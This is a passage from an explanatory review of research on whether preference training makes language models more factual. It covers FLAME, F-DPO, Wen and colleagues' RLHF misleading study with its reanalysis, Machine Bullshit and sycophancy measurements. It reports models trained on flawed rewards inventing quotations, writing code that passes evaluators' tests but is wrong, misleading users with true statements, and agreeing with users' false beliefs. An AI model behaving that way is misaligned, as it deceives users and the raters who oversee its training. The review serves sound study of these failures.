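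Results for models trained on human preferences at scale are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat 70B, Meta's RLHF model, had a precision of 33.2% on biographies, compared with 44.7% for their fine-tuned model. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, found the opposite with the 7-billion-parameter version, which reached 74.8% on biographies, compared with 70.1% for their own fine-tuned model. The two models were level on medical questions.

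Meta's chat models also had different supervised training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. The choice of people may also have affected the results. Tian and colleagues used well-known people, whereas the other test included obscure ones, about whom a model that writes longer answers has more chances to make mistakes.

### Who decides what is true

In the F-DPO experiment, GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and judged the results, without looking anything up. If it mistakes a false claim for a true one, the claim will count as factual in both training and testing, and the trained model's apparent accuracy will improve. Its judgements are therefore correctness feedback only where its own information is right. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such shared errors. On a sample of outputs, the judge's scores correlated at 0.8 with human scores.

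The labels also depend on more than truth, because the labelling prompt instructed GPT-4o-mini to be extremely strict and to fail any answer that was vague, unverifiable or missing critical facts. A model trained on them learns to write answers that are specific and complete as well as true.

The paper's largest improvement was on held-out prompts like those in the training data, where Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the same judge gave the original model a rate of only 1.7%, which rose to 3.0% after F-DPO. The judge's helpfulness score on the held-out prompts also rose, from 4.76 to 7.07 out of 10. The original model's answers to those prompts were apparently poor in general, so the fivefold reduction can't be read as a fivefold reduction in false beliefs.

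TruthfulQA is a more independent test because its answer key does not come from GPT-4o-mini. When Qwen2.5-14B had to pick the one true answer from several options, it scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This test measures accuracy in the strict sense, and the result supports the claim that labels about truth can raise it. But the result covers one model and a benchmark built around misconceptions, where a model is especially likely to give a false answer despite having learned the true one.

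Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people from a model and used FActScore to check the claims against an external reference, Wikipedia. They formed every possible pair of biographies of the same person, up to 13,320 in total, and in each pair labelled the biography with the larger share of supported claims as preferred. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO and tested it on 59 other people. They did the same for questions about medical conditions.

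Llama 2 7B's precision on biographies rose from 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 89.5% after this training, and its precision on medical questions rose from 63.5% to 78.3%. FActScore supplied both the labels and the test, so the model could have learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes. To check, the team paid people to count the errors in answers from the older Llama 1 7B, using the relevant Wikipedia articles. By the human count, precision rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. Most of the improvement was therefore real, at least when judged against Wikipedia.

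A variant of the method ranked responses by a model's own confidence, without any external reference. GPT-3.5 turned each claim in a response into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times. If 18 of the answers were "the cello", the claim scored 0.9. A response's score was the average of its claims' scores.

With these labels, Llama 2's precision rose to 84.6% on biographies, roughly three quarters of the gain from the Wikipedia labels, and to 70.4% on medical questions, roughly half of the gain. This is quite strong evidence that a model already has information about which of its claims are doubtful.

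As described, the method doesn't check whether the most frequent answer agrees with the claim. A biography that called Yo-Yo Ma a flautist would also score 0.9 for that claim, because the question would be the same. The score therefore measures the model's confidence about the subject of a claim. It can steer the model away from subjects it has learned little about, but it can't correct a false statement about a subject it has learned well, or an error it is confident about.

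### Raters with the sources in front of them

Human preferences have also made a model more factual. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a small older model, to write long answers to questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. They compared ordinary RLHF, which uses preferences between whole answers, with a version in which raters marked each error and separate reward models learned to detect different kinds of error.

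Human annotators who checked answers to 200 test questions found far fewer factual errors after preference RLHF than in the supervised model's answers. The improvement was smaller on an automatic measure, a reward model that detects factual errors. It detected none in 74.9% of the supervised model's sentences, 78.1% after preference RLHF and 81.6% after training on marked errors. This reward model was one of those used in the marked-error training, which probably inflates that method's score, but it was not used in preference RLHF.

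For example, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the supervised model named Arthur Meighen and gave his term as 1920 to 1926. After preference RLHF, the model correctly gave two separate terms, from July 1920 to December 1921 and from June to September 1926, but it also gave, unasked, the years in which he led his party. Overall, preference RLHF made irrelevant and repetitive text more common.

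The raters had unusually good information, because they could see the same passages as the model and an answer written by a person. The team chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification task, and told them to base their preferences on all the errors they could find. The workers spent about six minutes on each question. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, had to search for their own evidence.

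These preferences were close to correctness feedback, since a true answer and an equally polished false one would often get different ratings. The definition of a factual error was also narrower than usual. A claim counted as wrong if the passages contradicted or did not support it, so the model could avoid errors by copying from the passages, without recalling anything.

The experiment supports the argument that preferences can improve factuality even when the signal is weak. The preference reward model matched raters' preferences on only 57.2% of held-out pairs, little better than chance, yet training with it still reduced factual errors. One would expect this if most of the reward model's mistakes cancelled out. Marking individual errors worked better and took raters no longer than giving preferences.

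### Longer answers, shorter answers and refusals

A model can raise its factual precision by saying less. If it writes more, it can make more false claims without becoming less reliable. Counting correct and wrong claims separately helps to tell these effects apart. The table gives the average number of each per answer for the supervised model, before and after DPO. The 70B rows come from *FLAME* and the 7B rows from Tian and colleagues.

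| Model and task | Basis for preferring an answer | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, biographies | Helpfulness | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, AlpacaEval facts | Helpfulness | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, FAVA | Helpfulness | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, biographies | Fact check | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, AlpacaEval facts | Fact check | 16.7 → 17.5 | 29.0 → 19.0 |
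| Llama 2 70B, FAVA | Fact check | 21.2 → 20.0 | 25.8 → 15.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | Fact check | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | Confidence | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, medical | Fact check | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, medical | Confidence | 11.8 → 11.4 | 6.8 → 4.8 |

Training for helpfulness increased the number of wrong claims on every task, and Lin and colleagues conclude that standard training often leads to more false claims. But the number of correct claims also rose on every task. The answers were longer, by about a fifth for biographies and by almost two thirds or more on the other two sets.

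Before the training, between 37% and 45% of claims were correct on the three sets. Of the net increase in claims after it, about 30% were correct for biographies, 53% for AlpacaEval facts and 87% for FAVA. The additional claims therefore lowered accuracy on biographies and raised it on the other two sets.

For FAVA, this seems to conflict with the fall in precision from 54.4% to 52.9% reported above. The published figure is an average over answers, so a two-sentence answer counts as much as a two-page one. Pooled over all claims, precision instead rises from 45% to 51%. Both measures are reasonable, so whether the training appears to have helped depends on the choice of measure.

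Training on fact-checked pairs had a different effect. For the larger model's biographies, DPO removed 1.3 correct claims and 2.9 wrong ones per answer, so part of the improvement came from saying less. On AlpacaEval facts, it removed ten wrong claims per answer and slightly increased the number of correct ones, even though answers got longer. For the smaller model, fact-checked training increased correct claims and reduced wrong ones on both tasks, which dropping claims alone cannot do.

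Ranking by confidence comes closer to just making the model say less, but the omissions were selective. On biographies, the 7B model made 7% fewer correct claims and 60% fewer wrong ones. If it had dropped claims at random, both would have fallen by the same proportion and precision would not have changed. So the training drew on information in the model about how reliable its claims were.

*FLAME* has an example of both behaviours. Asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the model trained for helpfulness wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the model trained on both sets of pairs wrote a fairly short one. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, both wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. Users would arguably want a shorter answer only where the model has little information, but a measure that ignores how much an answer contains would reward shortening everything.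 The standard version of FActScore penalises answers with fewer than ten claims for this reason. Lin and colleagues left the penalty out on the grounds that their helpfulness test covers missing detail. On their measure, an answer that makes only one claim therefore scores 100% if that claim is true.

Counting correct claims also has a weakness, because the true but irrelevant filler described earlier raises the count. Tian and colleagues addressed this problem on the medical questions by counting a claim as correct only if GPT-3.5 also classified it as relevant.

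Longer answers can also be more accurate. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on relevance in their marked-error method. The version with the longest answers wrote 46% more text than the version with the shortest, and 86% of its sentences had no detected factual error, compared with 76%. The longer answers took more material from the passages. Length seems to reduce accuracy mainly when the model has to write from memory.

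Some of F-DPO's reduction in "hallucinations" could also come from refusals, though the paper's examples don't show how much. In one example, a user asked for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO complied, and GPT-4o-mini scored its answer 1 out of 10 for factuality on the grounds that it promoted illegal activity. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Refusing may well be the better response, but it doesn't show whether the model gets facts right.

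### When true answers are bad examples

Fact-checked labels can also make a model less accurate. Lin and colleagues found this in a pilot study in which Llama 2 7B wrote biographies. The base model got 39.1% of its claims right when given a few examples in the prompt, and 55.4% with access to retrieved documents. Because the retrieval-based biographies are more accurate on average, an obvious approach is to use DPO with them as the preferred answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers.

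The resulting model got only 23.5% of its claims right. It made 34.9 wrong claims per biography, compared with 23.7 before DPO. When the team instead paired biographies that the base model had written unaided, and used FActScore to pick the preferred one in each pair, the share of claims the model got right rose from 37.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 41.6%.

The people in the test were different from those in the training data, so learning that one person was born in 1931 could not help with another. The habit of stating certain kinds of detail does carry over to new people. The retrieval-based biographies contained details that the model did not know, and DPO rewarded it for writing such details. At test time it had no documents, so it made up the details. When both biographies in a pair were the model's own, the better one was better partly because it kept to things the model could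 get right.

This limits what correctness feedback can do, and it also explains why supervised fine-tuning on good human answers can be harmful. The base Llama 2 70B model, prompted with a few examples, wrote biographies with 53.1% precision. Fine-tuning on human-written answers reduced this to 44.7%, a much larger drop than the 2.4 points from helpfulness pairs. The fine-tuned model made more correct claims than the base model, which made 15.3 correct and 13.5 wrong claims per biography, but it also made roughly twice as many errors.

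The full *FLAME* recipe therefore trains the model on its own sampled answers for instructions that call for facts, and on human answers for the rest. It then applies DPO to both sets of pairs. Compared with the standard recipe of human answers and helpfulness pairs, this reduced wrong claims per biography from 35.0 to 28.5 and increased correct ones from 24.6 to 25.9. The results on the other two test sets were similar, and the judge rated the two models about equally helpful. However, none of the trained models matched the base model's 53.1% precision on biographies.

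### Short questions and larger models

The changes in long answers did not carry over to short ones. Lin and colleagues also tested their models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The supervised model picked the right answer 30.8% of the time, compared with 30.5% after training on helpfulness pairs, 31.8% after fact-checked pairs and 30.8% after both. They regard these differences as insignificant. The same training had removed about a third of the wrong claims on AlpacaEval facts.

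Together with the flat exam scores for GPT-4 and the flat MMLU scores in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, this suggests that preference training mostly affects which claims a model makes. If it added knowledge, multiple-choice scores should rise too. The main exception is the F-DPO result on TruthfulQA, where training used labels about truth.

The controlled experiments all used fairly small or old models. The largest, Llama 2 70B, dates from 2023, and the 2026 F-DPO experiments used no proprietary models and none above 14 billion parameters. Chaduvula and colleagues report that F-DPO helped larger models more, and suggest that this is because larger models have more knowledge to bring out. Their results fit that trend only loosely. The hallucination rate fell by 89% for the 14-billion-parameter model and by 31% for the 1-billion-parameter model, but by only 6% for Gemma-2-9B, which had few hallucinations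 to begin with.

A more knowledgeable model should have a true answer among its samples more often, and better labels can help when it does. But its errors may also be harder for raters and automatic judges to spot, which would make the same training less effective. Experiments at 14 billion parameters can't show which effect is stronger in a frontier model.

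## Whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing

Preference training may make people believe a model's wrong answers more often, even when it doesn't change how many wrong answers the model gives. That would be harmful in itself, and it would also weaken later training, since raters cannot mark down errors they accept as correct.

Persuasiveness here means how often an answer gets people to accept its conclusion. It overlaps with fluency, but a well-written answer may convince few readers if it gives no reasons, and a clumsy one may convince most of them if it contains what looks like a decisive quotation.

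### Three rewards

The best-known experiment on this question is also a disputed one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had paid evaluators judge the outputs of small models before and after reinforcement learning. Their hypothesis involves three rewards:

- **True correctness** is what the developer wants, such as a match with a carefully prepared answer key.
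- **Human judgement** is what one evaluator decides in a few minutes.
- **The training reward** is an automatic score that stands in for human judgement.

The hypothesis is that the tricks that raise the training reward also work on human evaluators. They may not, since over-optimisation often produces text that scores well but is obviously bad.

For the reading task, the team used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The team trained Llama 2 7B on this task twice, once with a task-specific reward model and once with a general one. The task-specific model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two models' answers.

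For the programming task, the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B on APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators checked programs in a pilot. Those evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with evaluators' verdicts.

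Strictly speaking, a reward based on two tests is poor correctness feedback, not a preference signal. The programming results therefore show what happens when answers are checked about as superficially as a person in a hurry would check them.

### What the evaluators approved

The evaluators on the reading task were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an output. The table shows the results on 250 questions per task.

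| Training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct. The team calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

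If correctness is treated as constant, the figures imply that evaluators approved more wrong outputs but mostly not more correct ones. If they had simply become more generous, they would have approved more of both. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so practically all of the net increase in approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, the error rate rose by more than approval did, so evaluators approved fewer correct answers than before.

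Wen and colleagues also ruled out the explanations that the programmers made less effort or that a few easily fooled people drove the result. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading set-ups and for 90% of the programmers, although the last result is barely significant because there were only ten programmers.

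A further run used true correctness as the training reward. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors more convincing.

### Convincing but less readable

On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent. In one example about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of dollar figures, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

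The programs show more clearly that an answer can be persuasive without being fluent. After training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so they were harder to read. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full tests but all of the evaluator's. The original model's program for the same problem was clearly laid out and passed 58.3% of the full tests, but it failed the first test the evaluator tried.

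The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Fixing these mistakes is an improvement if the rest of the program is right, but otherwise it makes it harder for evaluators to notice that the program is wrong.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. As in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The original team's published model already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions before reinforcement learning.

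The cause seems to have been the code that prepared the training examples, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, it answered no in roughly 86–88% of cases. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story.

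A model that answered every settled question correctly and guessed on the others would score about 57%, or a little more if the wording of the options offered a clue. So even an excellent training signal could not have raised accuracy much. A reward model that cannot see the story could not have provided such a signal, because it can judge only whether an argument sounds plausible. Accuracy probably had some room to improve, since training on true correctness did raise it, but the model could learn mostly how to argue from this reward.

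The human results stand despite the missing stories, because the evaluators had the passage and still accepted more wrong arguments after training. However, the missing stories change the explanation for those results. Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as a common RLHF pipeline, but a developer who noticed that the model could not read most of the story would normally fix this before training.

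The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment. Most descriptions were intact, so the increase in false positives on this task is harder to dismiss, but it concerns a two-test check, not human preferences.

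### With the story restored

In their corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 cannot take such long inputs. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt and had the model in training reason before choosing an answer, rather than choose first and justify the choice afterwards, as in the original. With a general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

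They then restored the original faults, shortening the stories given to the model and withholding them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement in the corrected run.

The same comparison is less informative about misleading answers. Chandna and colleagues report that "reward hacking", by which they mean rising reward with falling accuracy, disappeared even with the faults restored. But Wen and colleagues had claimed only that approval rises while correctness stays about the same. A run in which reward rises and accuracy stays near 50% fits that description quite well. The reanalysis had no human evaluators, so it could not test whether the run's wrong answers became more convincing.

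The study also covers only one of the three set-ups. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, so the team could not test every change separately, and either the newer model or the new prompts might explain why accuracy no longer fell. In the appendix, one training curve starts at 36%, well below the 50% expected by chance with two options. Some responses were cut off before reaching an answer, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish in the required format.

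The reward also used more information than the phrase "general reward model" suggests. The prompts in the appendix tell the judge to decide whether the answer is correct, and describe a tool that labels a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word. The tool provides a small amount of correctness feedback. It can't show that an argument is right, but it exposes invented quotations, which had been one of the trained model's most effective tactics.

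Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, meant to reflect real judges, who lack the time to check a long article for every answer. They regard the behaviour as unintended because they did not prompt the model to deceive anyone or reward deception as such. They added that cutting long inputs is common in widely used training software.

It's fair to say that plenty of raters judge answers without reading the sources. But the reward model in this experiment had less information than the evaluators, who could search the passage for three minutes. It also had less than the judges in the earlier debate study that the team used as a template. Those judges didn't have the whole story either, but they had verified quotations and, in some versions, an opponent arguing the other side. And a hurried judge is no reason to hide the story from the model. Hiding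 it removes the option of being right, which makes it hard to learn much about whether a model prefers persuasion to truth.

The corrected run is useful evidence that preference training can raise accuracy. Llama 3.1 can answer questions about a story it is given, but before training it did so unreliably in this format. A reward model that also had the story in its input gave higher scores to better-supported answers. Wu and colleagues got a similar result with raters who had the relevant Wikipedia passages in front of them. In both cases, the model and the judge of its answers had access to the evidence.

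Neither team tested what happens when the model has information that the person reading its answer lacks. This is common in deployment, because models often have documents or tool results that the user never sees.

### When the model has the facts and the user does not

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a shopping experiment that comes close to this case. They studied versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B trained with RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. In each scenario, an assistant helped a user choose between three products. The assistant had a table of the products' features, but the user could directly see only their prices.

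The researchers varied the table's information on whether the cheapest of the three products had the feature the user wanted. The table below shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that this product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

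A claim counts as accurate here if it matches the assistant's information, so the assistant must express uncertainty when the table doesn't give the answer. By this measure, average accuracy across the three conditions fell from 71% to 44%, while the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

The training might have made the model worse at telling which features a product had. To test this, Liang and colleagues compared its claims to users with its answers to multiple-choice questions about the same facts. They took the probability p that it assigned to a statement being true, and recorded whether it then asserted the statement to the user (y = 1) or denied it (y = 0). Their "Bullshit Index" is

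BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index of 0 means the model's claims depend closely on its own estimates, and an index of 1 means the two are unrelated. A model that reliably asserted the opposite of its estimates would also score 0, because Liang and colleagues follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in distinguishing liars from people who do not care what is true. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, but had mostly not become confused about them.

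This is a counterexample to the argument that preference training brings out information a model already has. The correct information was in the model's input, but training made the model less likely to pass it on because people preferred the wrong answer.

RLHF also led to more "paltering", which is misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. A test of factual precision would not penalise paltering, because the statements are true. The researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language worsened the choices people made after talking to the assistant. With RLHF, the estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 to 0.53).

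The shopping scenarios favour this result because a user's satisfaction at the moment of advice depends on hearing good news, and the researchers looked at the cheapest product because a positive answer about it would please the user most. The four kinds of misleading language they tracked became 27–58% more frequent in these scenarios, but only 8–10% more frequent in a broader set of advice scenarios and 4–10% on political questions.

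The labels, which a language model (o3-mini) assigned to the responses, are another weakness. People who did the same task agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, although the model's labels matched the majority view in 70–90% of cases. The figures for false product claims are probably more reliable than those for paltering, because it is simpler to judge whether the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

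Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. Their doubts concern hired annotators, who are usually less invested in the answer and may have more time and better information. The shopping experiment is closer to user feedback, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions might seem to.

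### What makes an answer persuasive

Experiments on political persuasion suggest why a wrong answer with plenty of apparent evidence is so convincing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared 17 language models on 707 political issues. Where a larger model, a different prompt or further training led to conversations with more claims, it also made them more persuasive. But the forms of training that increased persuasion also systematically reduced accuracy.

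*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in these experiments, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when the prompt told it to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. This was an effect of prompting, not training, but it suggests a risk when raters reward answers for being well supported, because a model can increase the number of supporting claims more easily than the number of true ones.

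*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a model that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 questions alone about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The researchers prompted the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

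When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the right assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Raters in preference training are usually closer to the second situation, since nobody tells them afterwards whether the answer they preferred was correct.

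These models argued for a side because they were prompted to, so the study does not measure the effect of RLHF. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. But the study does test the assumption that the truth is easier to argue for. Jones and colleagues found little sign of this, except when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

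## Agreement with the user and stated confidence

Raters may also prefer a wrong answer because it agrees with the user or sounds confident. Agreeing with a false belief directly lowers accuracy. Unwarranted confidence doesn't necessarily change any answer, but it makes right answers harder for readers to distinguish from wrong ones.

### Repeating the user's view

Sycophancy is the tendency to give the user's view instead of the correct answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked factual questions with and without a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure. The remark lowered accuracy by up to 27%, and it affected Llama 2 most and GPT-4 least.

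In one test, the user replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer in which they had stated high confidence with a wrong one. In another test, the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often analysed the poem without correcting the error, although each could identify the poet when asked.

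The same models gave the correct answer when the user expressed no view, so missing knowledge doesn't explain these failures. Most benchmarks would not detect them, because their questions rarely include a user's opinion. A model can therefore become less accurate in conversation while its benchmark scores stay the same.

Agreement is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count it as sycophancy only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

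### Agreement in comparison data

To find out what raters reward, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the rater's choice for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurately as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

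Other things being equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. GPT-4 judged truthfulness, so the regression could not fully separate its effect from that of agreement. If GPT-4 missed some errors and users were usually right, part of the effect attributed to agreement would be due to correctness.

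Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate them by first grading whether the user's claim was valid. They then used three sets of human comparisons and scored how agreeable each answer was on a seven-step scale. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
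|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because raters favour answers that agree with users who are right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured agreement with unsound moral or interpersonal claims. The paper's main results don't include a figure for false factual claims, which would be the most relevant to accuracy.

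Even harmless preferences can train a reward model to favour agreement with the user over accuracy. Suppose users are right in 80% of the comparisons and the reward model can't judge their claims for itself. Rewarding agreement would then fit the data well, but would fail when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they examined only the labels and did not train a model on them.

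*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests another source of bias. A rater who shares the user's misconception will think an answer that agrees with it is correct. The paper conjectures that this problem is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this conjecture, since its users vote on answers to their own prompts, but the three datasets also differ in their topics and instructions.

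Using independent raters only partly solves the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared answers that persuasively agreed with answers that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who did not hold the misconception, and had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

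The agreeing answers were unusually convincing because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 samples using another reward model. A second test measured how much a better judge could help. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers per misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for a perfect judge. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the model had produced a truthful answer but the reward model picked a sycophantic one.

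### How training amplifies agreement

The solution formula from earlier shows how a bias in the scores changes behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies it to prompts that contain a false belief. Let p be the reference model's probability of agreeing with that belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Training changes the probability of agreement by

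p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀, and less common if it is smaller. Training has little effect on questions where the model almost always corrects the user, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. For example, if agreeing answers score half a point higher and β is 0.5, a 20% chance of agreeing rises to 40%, but a 1% chance rises only to 2.7%.

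As in the earlier worked example, average scores determine the direction of the change when training is weak (a large β). When training is strong, a few very high-scoring answers can matter more. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Corrections then average 1 point and agreeing answers 0.3. If 20% of answers agree with the user before training, agreement falls to 17% at β = 2, but rises to 21% at β = 1 and 58% at β = 0.5. A developer who looked only at a weakly trained model would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

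In the paper, researchers tested these predictions with public reward models. They took a set of factual questions in which the user expressed a mistaken view and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as predicted. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the supervised model it started from.

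This helps to explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model made assistants less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat mistakes about poets and to praise arguments that the user liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

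One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The paper derives the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level, but does not test it in training. A developer has to know which beliefs are false to apply it, so the penalty is a form of correctness feedback. Penalising all agreement would not require this knowledge, but would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

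Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for this.

They then trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps with each set of instructions, and with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original instructions, 36.9% with the opposite ones and 37.9% with neutral ones. The difference between the original and opposite instructions was 0.3 points after ten steps and grew throughout training. The effect was small even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, and some randomly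 chosen values raised inappropriate agreement while others lowered it.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

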